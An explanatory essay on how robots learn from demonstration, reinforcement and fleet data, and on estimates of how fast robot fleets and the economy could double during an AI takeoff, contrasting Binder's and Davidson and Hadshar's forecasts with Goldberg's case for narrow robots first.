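# Robot fleets that learn from their own work: could deployment, data and manufacturing compound during an AI takeoff?

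## How robots learn from data, and the proposed loop from fleet to skill

AI takeoff is the process in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to being so capable that it could decide the fate of civilization. Writers on the subject disagree mostly about how fast this would happen. A soft takeoff would take years or decades, while a hard takeoff would take months, days or minutes.

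These definitions come from Alignment Forum's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on a discussion site for AI safety research. It also says one reason to expect the slower version is that an AI may have to learn from physical feedback that arrives only in real time. A report from the foundation Open Philanthropy puts more weight on an earlier period, which starts when AI has a huge impact but is still below human level and ends when it matches people. Physical work matters in both accounts because even if software designs a better power station, people or robots still have to build it.

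Embodied capability means which physical tasks a machine can do, and how reliably and quickly it does them. It has lagged behind language ability, and a common explanation is a shortage of suitable data. Language models learned from text already written for other purposes, and developers can train a model on any passage by hiding the next word and having the model predict it. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that no comparable public stock of data exists for robots. A robot needs records that pair sensor readings with the motor commands that came next. An ordinary video of someone folding a towel shows the cloth and the hands, but doesn't record joint angles or commands. Someone therefore has to create the data, which usually takes as long as doing the task itself.

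Figure's announcement *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* suggests that new data alone can teach a robot a new task. Figure makes humanoid robots, and its model Helix had been turning packages the right way round in a logistics setting. The company added a dataset of folding, without changing the model's architecture or training settings, and the robot then folded towels. Figure reported this result itself and gave no success rate.

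### Folding a towel by imitation

A robot's policy is the trained model that turns what it senses into its next movements. Towels are a good test of a policy because, as Figure notes, they change shape constantly and have no single correct place to grasp. An industrial arm that repeats a fixed path would soon miss the towel.

Training usually starts with demonstration data, which are recordings of a person, or a robot under human control, doing the task. The common way to make them is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. For example, the operator folds a towel with the robot's arms while a computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a typical set-up with three cameras, two arms that each have six joints and a gripper, and 50 commands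 a second. Each command is a list of 14 numbers, one for each joint and gripper. A one-minute fold yields 3,000 such lists, each stored with the images and joint positions from that moment.

A single demonstration of folding a towel is of little use, because the next towel will lie differently. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) addresses this by starting with towels in three typical positions (horizontal, vertical and slightly disordered) and gradually adding more varied positions, so that the policy first learns to find and grasp a towel under easy conditions.

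Behavioural cloning is the plainest way to learn from such recordings: the policy copies the person. Write $o_i$ for what the sensors registered at moment $i$, $a_i$ for the movement the operator then commanded, and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. In its simplest form, training changes $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error over all $n$ recorded moments:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i)-a_i\rVert^2$$

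This formula can fail when operators do the same task in different ways. If they grasp the left corner half the time and the right corner the other half, the movement with the smallest average error goes to the middle, where there is no corner. Many current policies avoid this with a method called flow matching, which *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes. Training blends a recorded movement with random noise and teaches the model the direction from the blend back to the movement. In use, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the learned direction in several small steps, so it can reach the left corner one time and the right corner another.

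Amin and colleagues identify two limits of copying. A cloned policy can at best match its demonstrations, and its errors compound. For example, a slightly poor grasp leaves the towel in a state that few or no recordings contain, so the robot's next movement is worse, and before long it is pulling at a crumpled heap.

### Trial, reward and correction

Reinforcement learning can use data that includes bad movements. The robot attempts the task by itself, a person or an automated system scores the outcome, and training makes the movements that led to good outcomes more likely. Amin and colleagues use a simple reward rule that suits almost any task. It subtracts one point for every time step and many more if the attempt fails. The total therefore measures how long the robot took, with a failure counted as a very long time.

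A score that arrives at the end leaves open which of several thousand movements earned it. To settle that, Amin and colleagues train a second model, a value function $V$, which estimates from the robot's observations how many steps remain until success (as a negative number, so that higher is better). They then compute the advantage of a stretch of $N$ steps, where $r$ is the reward at each step:

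$$A=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function estimates that a half-folded towel needs 1,000 more steps. The robot works for 50 steps, and the estimate falls to 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot made more progress than expected. If it had dropped a corner and the estimate had risen to 1,100, the advantage would have been −150. The policy then trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with a text tag that marks whether each advantage cleared a threshold. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the tag "positive", so it produces the kind of movements that were associated with good results.

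Two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, split among four robots and made without human corrections, raised successful folds per hour by about 50%. People still reset the scene and judged which attempts had succeeded. They also have to decide what counts as failure. *ALOE* (2026), which trains a robot to fold T-shirts starting from 150 demonstrations, penalises it for closing the gripper on nothing, picking up several layers at once, or starting to fold before the garment is flat.

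Trial and error is hard to begin without demonstrations, because a robot that moves at random may never fold a towel even once, and then there is no success to reward. The newsletter Understanding AI recounts a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. Rewarding only the finished job did not work. Adding rewards for intermediate steps did, after 50 hours of training, and 25 human demonstrations cut that to about six hours. Real robots have a further reason to start with some skill, because each attempt uses up time, equipment and energy, often needs a person to supervise, and may damage something (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*).

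Intervention data are recordings of a person correcting or taking over from a robot that is failing. A demonstration shows a competent towel fold from start to finish, whereas an intervention starts from the kind of mistake that the robot's own policy makes. The operator's commands also provide an example of a better movement, which the score from an unaided trial does not. *ClothDojo* (2026) describes recent garment-folding systems that combine the three sources in order, with demonstrations to establish the behaviour, autonomous runs to expose failures, and human corrections for the states in which those failures occur.

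Amin and colleagues observe that correcting a robot by taking over mid-task is disruptive, that even expert operators do it inconsistently, and that it does little for subtler qualities such as overall speed. They use corrections for large mistakes and reinforcement learning for refinement.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers usually start a towel-folding policy with pretraining, which is broad training on varied data, and then use post-training to adapt it to a particular task or robot. *$\pi_0$* (2024), an earlier model description, explains why both are needed. A policy trained only on carefully chosen examples doesn't learn to recover from mistakes because it sees few of them, while one trained only on the broader, rougher data doesn't learn to work efficiently or robustly.

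The broad data need not come from robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) pretrains on recordings from handheld grippers used by people. It then post-trains on a mixture that is 85% the company's own robot recordings, partly to transfer the skill from the handheld gripper to a robot's arm.

Amin and colleagues use data from working robots in post-training, one task at a time. For each new round, they go back to the pretrained model and train it again on all the data gathered for that task. More data from folding therefore makes the robots better at folding. For a growing fleet to make robots capable in general, data from handling towels, crates and screws would also have to improve performance on work the fleet has never done, which is what pretraining does now.

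### The loop

The proposal at the centre of the debate is a deployment-data flywheel, a loop in which working robots produce data, the data improves the robots, and better robots go to work in greater numbers. It has four links:

1. Factories make robots.
2. Employers and households put the robots to work.
3. The work yields usable data.
4. The data raises the robots' skill.

Skill then feeds back into the second link, because more people want a robot that folds nine out of ten towels than one that folds five. If robots can also do the work of building robots, skill feeds into the first link as well. This second return path connects the flywheel to the idea of an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows at an accelerating rate once machines do all the work of making more machines.

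The loop is attractive because robots can share a policy. A developer can copy an improved policy to every compatible robot in a fleet, whereas a person who masters a difficult fold has to teach each colleague separately. Wang and colleagues describe the loop this way, and argue that a fleet encounters a range of objects, places and rare failures that no single robot would. They tested part of it with 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. One shared policy improved as experience came in and reached an average success rate of 95%. Because the fleet stayed at 16, the experiment provides evidence about the third and fourth links, but not about whether better skill brings more robots into use. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies the same two links with training fleets of up to 96 robots, and holds the collection time per robot fixed to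 see how performance changes as the fleet and its total experience grow.

"Usable" carries a good deal of weight in the third link. The supply of data is the number of robots, times the hours each one works, times the share of those hours that teaches the policy something. Take 1,000 robots that work 100 hours a week, and suppose that one hour in a thousand contains anything new. The fleet produces 100 useful hours a week, which five teleoperators could match if each recorded 20 good hours. (The numbers are invented; the real share is one of the main points in dispute.)

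A binding constraint is the input that sets the pace at a given time, so that more of any other input would change little. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives an example from the present economy, where building more factories would achieve little because there would be no workers to staff them. Labour is the binding constraint in that case. In the robot loop, skill is the binding constraint if laundries turn robots away because they drop too many towels, since a second robot factory would only add to the stock in the warehouse. If the robots fold well but laundries have to wait a year for delivery, the constraint is manufacturing, and another million hours of folding data would hardly matter. Demand or legal permission can also be the constraint, when good robots are available but no one is able or willing to use them. The constraint can move from one link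 to another as the loop runs, so "data limits robots" can be true in one year and false a few years later.

The loop is hard to start because several of its steps depend on one another. Robots must do some useful work before that work can supply data, but they probably need a fair amount of data before they can do useful work. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem, and engineers also call it the cold-start problem.

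There are four views on how the loop will go, or whether it is needed. The first is that fleets will grow quickly once AI can direct them, and that larger fleets will then produce the data. Binder recently argued for the fast growth. Goldberg (2025), in *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, argues that narrow robots must come first, built with AI and conventional engineering so that they earn a return in real businesses and collect data as they work. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, a robotics essay from It Can Think, argues that working robots yield little useful data, because a robot reliable enough to employ rarely meets a situation it could learn from. Others, including Pathak, expect developers to be able to train robots before deployment, using simulation varied enough to prepare them for the real world.

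## The case that robot fleets could double every year or so

Robots that can do factory work can build more robots, which can then help build the next ones. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), researchers at Forethought, estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that the number of working robots would at first double in about a year once AI can control robots well. The most recent doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reached a similar figure from government data on what each industry buys from every other.

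### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour, because AI will probably be good at planning before robots are good at handling objects. A factory worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow the job and suggest the next step. The AI could also coordinate many people on a complicated project and change the plan as they work.

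Davidson and Hadshar think this would raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become roughly twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better-run organisations would triple output, which is about the gap between top firms and average ones. Office workers who take manual jobs after AI replaces them would double it again. Together these multiply output by 12, which they round to 10. The last doubling looks generous, because as many people would have to take up manual work as already do it. The gain also happens only once, since there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work.

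Fully autonomous robot factories come next. A network of factories would make robots, the parts for them and the machines that make the parts, all without human labour, so no single robot would need to copy itself. The robot doubling time matters most from this point on, because the workforce can grow as fast as factories can build it. The final stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger structures. Small things are quicker to build than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a guide to how short doubling times could become. A rat population can double in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days.

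They expect the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion, which is a rapid rise in AI's cognitive abilities once AI can do AI research. One reason is that physical data is costly to collect. Another is that AI research covers a narrower range of tasks and avoids the messiness of the physical world.

They also expect it to run more slowly. By their estimate, the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and the computation a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. Robots are also harder to copy. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies of it straight away, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfected design.

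### Two estimates of the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI that can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies.

One estimate starts from US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures for 2022, when American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment. (Davidson and Hadshar give both figures in billions, but they must mean trillions. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses the same agency's data to put all private plant and equipment in the US at about $27 trillion.) If all that value took the form of new plant and equipment, manufacturers could duplicate what they have in 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

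Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time a little. The figure also leaves out the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. Davidson and Hadshar think that factories running day and night would more than make up for this, especially as robots should cost less than people. Finally, they expect better management by AI to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which gives six months to a year. This last step accounts for most of the improvement and is the least certain, because it relies on the same comparisons between average and excellent firms as the tenfold gain.

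The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that good AI would make it twice as productive as the average worker in each hour. It would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

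Five months is too short, mainly because today's price covers only a small part of the cost of a factory. A manufacturer can spread that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the fleet doubles every year, its earnings have to pay for a whole new set of factories in one year, so the factory part of the price becomes ten times larger. If that part is now a tenth of the price, the cost of a robot rises from $100,000 to $190,000, which its first year of work can cover. If it is a quarter, the cost rises to $325,000, which is more than the robot earns in a year. With a doubling time of two years, the factory part grows only fivefold and the robot earns $480,000 in that time, which is enough in either case.

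Construction time also limits growth. New factories usually take one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require finishing them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar judge that both problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so they move their estimate to between one and two years. They then allow for cheap AI reducing spending on human engineers and managers. If these people account for half the cost of a robot, the savings would halve the doubling time to about a year or less.

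Davidson and Hadshar trust this estimate less than the one from manufacturing data. Their main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years". They expect later doublings to be faster as experience makes robots cheaper. For comparison, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

### How fast an economy could copy itself

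Manufacturing can't double for long without more electricity, metal and buildings, and much of what it makes now, such as food and clothing, can't be used to build factories. An input-output table helps with both problems by listing what each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, together with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

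His starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy could then grow if it reinvested everything. Let $x$ be a list of each industry's yearly output and $g$ the growth rate. All output has to go to one of three uses:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

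Here $Ax$ is the materials that industries use up, $Dx$ is the output that replaces worn-out equipment, and $Kx$ is the stock of plant and equipment needed to produce $x$. To grow at rate $g$, the economy must add $gKx$ of new plant and equipment each year.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an economy has a single industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of equipment. That leaves 45 cents for expansion. If a dollar of yearly output needs 75 cents of plant, the economy can grow at a rate of $g = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60$ a year. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / g$, or about 14 months. With 400 industries, the proportions matter too, because extra steel is useless without enough machine tools to shape it. Von Neumann's method finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together, and the rate at which they grow.

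Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Binder assumes that robot bodies costing $30,000 each, controlled by AI in data centres, replace workers, so labour no longer limits growth. At $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

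The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as Binder adds more realistic assumptions. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
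| New equipment waits 1 month, new structures 6 months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The row for waiting times reflects construction lags. A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery that could otherwise be producing something, and this loss is greater when the economy is growing quickly. On average, the steel and machinery wait for only about half the construction time, because builders add them gradually.

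The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save. In a simpler calculation, Binder finds that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He thinks half is probably too low, since countries and companies that reinvested less than their rivals would fall behind.

Oil is the resource most likely to run short. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Binder estimates that without fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. His series gives about 1.5 years for solar power with four hours of battery storage and 1.4 years for nuclear power, before accounting for construction lags. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. He expects the extra cost of mining metals to slow growth only slightly.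 Copper miners would have to dig poorer ores, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

The results aren't specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with less detailed data for 18 rich countries. He found doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years, leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data had problems. He couldn't find reliable data for China.

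The doubling time is more sensitive to the cost of robots than his essay suggests. He writes that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without a significant effect on growth, but in the series, that change lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's operating hours. This is still extremely fast growth by historical standards.

These doubling times also apply only after the economy has reorganised. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output today and would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this shift while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Energy production, which he uses as a rough measure of the whole economy, takes 4.3 years to double at today's operating hours and 2.4 years if plants run around the clock. If construction takes longer and people save half of output, the around-the-clock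 figure also rises to 4.3 years, but the next doubling takes only 2.3 years.

The number of robots grows faster than the economy at first because there are so few of them. Binder's model has about 20 million robots after four years. Davidson and Hadshar count fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made, and growing from 100,000 to 20 million in four years would take nearly eight doublings, or about one every six months. The model probably understates the difficulty, since it assumes a single planner directs investment perfectly from the first day.

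### The skill that both estimates assume

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate starts when AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. Binder similarly assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already done, as he explains in the discussion below the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Both estimates therefore cover how quickly a skilled fleet could grow, but not how long it would take robots to become skilled.

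Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a related objection when sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. The poster thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. Binder accepts part of this in his series. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He says they may be right, but that this is a claim about technology, not economics.

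A robot that works slowly can still pay for itself, unlike one that can't do the job. Suppose the $100,000 robot works at a third of a person's speed but for three times as many hours. It then does $40,000 of work a year and pays for itself in two and a half years instead of five months. The fleet can still grow, but more slowly. Binder's case with tenfold costs supports the same conclusion, because a robot that does a tenth of the work is much like one that costs ten times as much.

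A robot that often needs help is a bigger problem, because human labour then limits growth again. If every ten robots need one person to watch them, the fleet can't usefully grow beyond ten times the number of people available, however many robot factories there are. Mistakes can also do more than waste time, for example when a robot damages the machine it is meant to assemble.

This leaves the cold-start problem. The yearly doubling figure already includes the skill that robot data is supposed to provide, so anyone who expects a growing fleet to supply the missing data can't assume that it will double every year from the start. Binder avoids the problem by arguing that AGI will be able to operate robots anyway. Davidson and Hadshar give robot data only a small role. They support their estimate of how quickly costs will fall partly by noting that twice as many robots would have twice as many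 chances to gather data and run experiments. They also cite the cost of physical data as one reason to expect physical work to be automated late, but don't estimate how long the delay would be.

### What if some tasks still need people?

Robots may learn most physical tasks but still fail at a few. Binder replies that workers freed from the other tasks can do these. If humans still handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is a little over four doublings, so at one doubling a year, engineers would have about four years to automate the remaining tasks.

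The reply depends heavily on how much of the work robots can do. If they can do half, production can only double before labour runs short; if they can do four-fifths, it can grow fivefold. Binder also treats workers as interchangeable, but someone who packed boxes last month would need time to train before repairing high-voltage equipment. The shortage might be worst in the skilled trades that are hardest to automate.

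The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) formalize this objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, production requires many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, and they call the slowest ones "weak links". For example, a factory with unlimited welding but no electrical inspection can't ship a safe product. They calibrated the model on past automation in the US and then simulated the future. In the simulation, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without any acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

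This differs from a doubling every year mainly because the two models start at different stages of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly automation will spread from how quickly it has spread before, while Binder's model starts once automation is complete. Weak links explain less of the difference, since Binder's model is even stricter about them. Its input-output table allows no substitution between inputs, so extra steel doesn't help an industry that runs short of electricity. Jones and Tonetti also find explosive growth eventually in a scenario where capital takes over all the work, although output over the next 75 years looks much the same as in their other scenarios.

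The forecast therefore bears directly on how long machines take to learn the remaining tasks, a question Binder sets aside. It is weak evidence, though. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as very preliminary and expect the numbers to change. They estimated how much of each industry was automated by asking ChatGPT, which they identify as the main weakness of their results.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) notes that the model he criticizes spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to concentrate research on the tasks holding up production. He also doubts that a model fitted to more than 40 years of data can capture what has changed in the last three to five years. He suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker whose numbers can grow through investment, but acknowledges that he hasn't built a model with these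 changes.

His point about research is persuasive for physical work, since automating the last task that stops a factory from running itself would be extremely valuable. But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee quick results, because if robots need thousands of hours of practice at a task, someone still has to arrange that practice.

### Chips, slow adoption and regulation

Readers of Binder's series raised chips as another possible constraint. One argued that chip-making is so complex and slow to expand that it could become the bottleneck after three or four doublings, even if it wasn't at first. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, and that manufacturers can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He acknowledged that a chip shortage within a broader industry might not show up in his data.

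Another reader suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up. That may not help much if the AI that controls robots needs those chips. Binder also notes that growth could slow considerably if computing cost a thousand times more than he assumes, although he doesn't expect costs to stay that high for long.

He thinks slow adoption is a weaker objection. He argues that it would only delay an industrial explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. In the second part of his series, he considers investors who put a fixed share of national output into a separate, fully automated sector. If they invest 13%, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, doubling takes about seven years longer, because the automated sector reinvests everything it produces and so can grow quickly from a small start.

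This is a good answer to whether rapid growth would happen, but a less reassuring one to how fast a takeoff would be. If output doubles every year, a four-year delay makes the economy one-sixteenth the size it would otherwise have been on a given date.

Regulation could cause such delays, or prevent the robots from being used at all. In an interview published by Forethought, Binder argued that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. His series offers some support for this if regulation mainly slows construction. A fully reinvesting economy would still double in about a year and a half if new structures took two years on average to become useful, which corresponds to about four years of construction.

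In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder redesigns production for cheap robot labour, for example by removing offices, and gets shorter doubling times of four to eight months. These figures assume that regulatory delays disappear entirely.

Binder expects regulation to slow the robots down but thinks a complete ban would be very hard to maintain. If one US state forbade them, companies could build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would have to stop every other country from developing or importing the technology.

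The argument is stronger against a permanent worldwide ban than against a few years of local restrictions. It also assumes that governments would allow the robots for the sake of large, visible profits, which would only appear once the robots worked well enough to earn them.

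## The case for starting with narrow robots that pay their way

A company could get around the cold-start problem by selling a robot that does one job well enough to be worth buying. Customers would then pay for the robot's working hours, and the company would get the data at almost no extra cost. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed this in an August 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial and in a longer version, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots, so he is recommending his own company's strategy.

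Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually. He also accepts computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that models trained on large amounts of data keep overtaking carefully designed methods. But he doubts this will happen soon in robotics, because most of the data doesn't exist yet.

### Where the 100,000 years come from

Developers measure text in words and robot data in hours, so comparing them requires a common unit. Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, suggested using human time, comparing how long a person would need to read a language model's training text with how long operators had spent controlling robots. Goldberg and his students built on this idea, using an average reading speed of 238 words a minute.

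In A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), an interview published by a robotics trade association, Goldberg applies this calculation to the AI model Qwen and gets about 1.2 billion hours. He counts 10,000 hours as a year, so the total is 120,000 years, which he usually rounds to 100,000. The largest robot dataset he knew of was Physical Intelligence's, at 10,000 hours, or about one year by the same measure. Many operators working in shifts had collected it in less than a calendar year.

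These are years of reading day and night. Converted with the true length of a year, the gap is

$$100{,}000 \times 365 \times 24 = 876{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

At 238 words a minute, that is about 12.5 trillion words. The figure is only a rough guide, and Goldberg has been inconsistent about what it includes. His written version counts text and images, but he told The Robot Report, in *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), that he had counted text. The estimate also depends on the choice of language model. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) gets 100 million hours from a similar calculation. Most of the difference comes from its smaller training set, of a little over 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rest from assuming a faster reader.

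### What the comparison assumes

The calculation treats an hour of robot data as worth an hour of reading. In Amin and colleagues' set-up, a robot records video and 180,000 commands an hour, while a person reads about 14,000 words in that time. The robot produces far more data, but each command is almost the same as the one before, and a robot waiting for its next towel records very little that is new.

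The It Can Think essay *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* pessimistically allows for this by assuming that each camera frame contains one useful token and that the robot records ten frames a second. One robot would then need over 6,000 years of continuous work to collect 2 trillion useful tokens. The essay raises this to 70,000 years because no robot collects useful data every second of the day. This is close to Goldberg's figure, although his assumes a much larger training set.

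Goldberg's comparison also takes robots to need as much data as language models, though he thinks they may need more. A sentence is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a robot has to turn video into movements, and each hand can move in three directions and rotate around three axes. This is a good reason to expect robotics to be harder, but we can't work out from it how much more data robots would need.

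On the other hand, robots can reuse a lot of what language models have learned. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, also from It Can Think, describes policies that attach a movement model to a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web. Such a policy can recognise a towel before it has been trained on any robot data, but it still has to learn how to move.

The most quoted version of the argument, that a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away, also depends on developers continuing to collect one year of data per year. Goldberg doesn't believe this, and told The Investor's Podcast in *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025) that he was exaggerating to make a point. The abstract of his November 2025 talk, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”*, instead describes the gap as a ratio of 100,000 to one.

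Growth in data collection would greatly shorten the timescale. If developers collected one year of data this year and doubled the amount every year, they would pass 100,000 years of data in year 17. If the amount grew tenfold every year, they would pass it in year six. A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock could collect that much in one year.

The fast fleet growth in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate wouldn't necessarily solve the problem soon, because the number of hours robots work can't be what matters most. Factories already had more than four million industrial robots in 2023, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. If they all ran continuously, they would work 40 times Goldberg's 100,000 years every year. Manufacturers save little of the data, and Goldberg thinks most of it would be too repetitive to train a general model anyway. A welding robot,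 for example, may follow the same path a million times.

The same essay estimates that a company could close the gap with 1,000 robots doing varied work. Collecting the full 70,000 robot-years of data would take them 70 years. If simulation and video of people each cut the amount of robot data needed by a factor of ten, collection would take 0.7 years and cost perhaps a billion dollars. The estimate therefore depends on both reductions, and the essay acknowledges that they may not multiply, for instance if the hard part is the contact between a gripper and an object, which only real robots record well. A reader also objected that a grasp learned with one type of robot may not work on another, so each type might need its own data.

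### Getting a robot good enough to sell

Goldberg looks for data from working robots partly because he sees problems with the alternatives. Teleoperation is slow, and YouTube's roughly 35,000 years of video contain no precise record of movement. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but when a robot handles objects, an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass of water.

His remedy starts with a task in which the objects vary but the job and the surroundings mostly stay the same, such as sorting packages. Developers train a model for the part that is hard to describe in equations, such as choosing where to grip an unfamiliar package. For the rest, they use what Goldberg calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning separate modules built on geometry and physics, each with a way to measure how well it works.

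Once the learned model has chosen a spot on a package, inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles that would bring the gripper there. A motion planner finds a path that avoids the sides of the bin. Feedback control compares the arm's actual position with the planned one many times a second and corrects the difference. None of this requires demonstration data, because the designers already know the arm's dimensions and how it moves. If the robot starts dropping packages, engineers can test the modules separately and replace the faulty one without retraining everything. Goldberg's *Is Data all you need?* (2024) describes how his group has used the same approach for untangling cables, suturing and bagging.

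Much of the work is unglamorous. Ambi's engineers had to calibrate cameras and arms, choose suction cups, adjust the lighting and prevent jams. Goldberg recalls that customers had little interest in the AI and wanted to know how much money the machine would save.

A robot that makes mistakes can still save money if the mistakes don't cost much. Ambi's system became worth buying when it picked up packages successfully more than 90% of the time, because when it drops one, usually someone only has to pick it up. If a robot drops one item in 100 and each drop wastes a dollar of labour, the mistakes cost an average of one cent per item handled, but they cost $200 per item if each drop destroys a silicon wafer worth $20,000.

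A working robot can record what happens. Ambi originally logged every pick so its staff could spot a worn suction cup or a camera that someone had knocked. The company later realised it could train models on the same records, and after four years it had the equivalent of 22 years of data from 100 million packages.

Real work also reveals gaps in laboratory tests. Goldberg's group had tried its robot on toys, car keys and oddly shaped 3D prints, but had hardly thought about bags, which are extremely common in shipping. Bags are difficult because if a suction cup lands on a fold, the bag can unfold as the robot lifts it and break the seal.

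Developers would then move to adjacent tasks, as Ambi did when it went from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg imagines robots progressing from moving things in warehouses to making things in factories, and finally to maintaining things, including repairs and care work in hospitals and homes. Each new job would supply data for the next. He doesn't expect a humanoid butler or surgeon within ten years. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (2026), an interview with Jim Euchner, he predicts steady progress from one application to the next instead of sudden leaps.

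### How far the examples support the plan

Ambi shows that a company can sell a narrow robot and learn from its work. But its first grasping skill came from Dex-Net, a project led by Goldberg's student Jeff Mahler, rather than from a working fleet. Dex-Net generated 6 million example grasps on models of 10,000 objects and used them to train a network. So this loop started with synthetic data, which Goldberg says is unreliable for handling objects. Lifting a package with a suction cup may be easy enough for a rough simulation to help.

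The move to stacking also gives only partial support. Warehouse images from Ambi's sorting work helped its new machine judge the shapes and positions of packages, but the machine learned its main new skill, stacking them, through reinforcement learning in simulation. The step from stacking boxes to assembling a gearbox is much larger, and errors become more expensive further along Goldberg's path. A robot may have to improve a great deal before the next group of customers will pay for it.

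His other example is the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars collect data on public roads and call on remote operators when they meet something unfamiliar. Goldberg writes that he has been told Waymo combines learned models with conventional engineering. He considers driving much easier than handling objects, because a car has to avoid touching anything while a robot hand has to make contact.

### Would more data make the engineering unnecessary?

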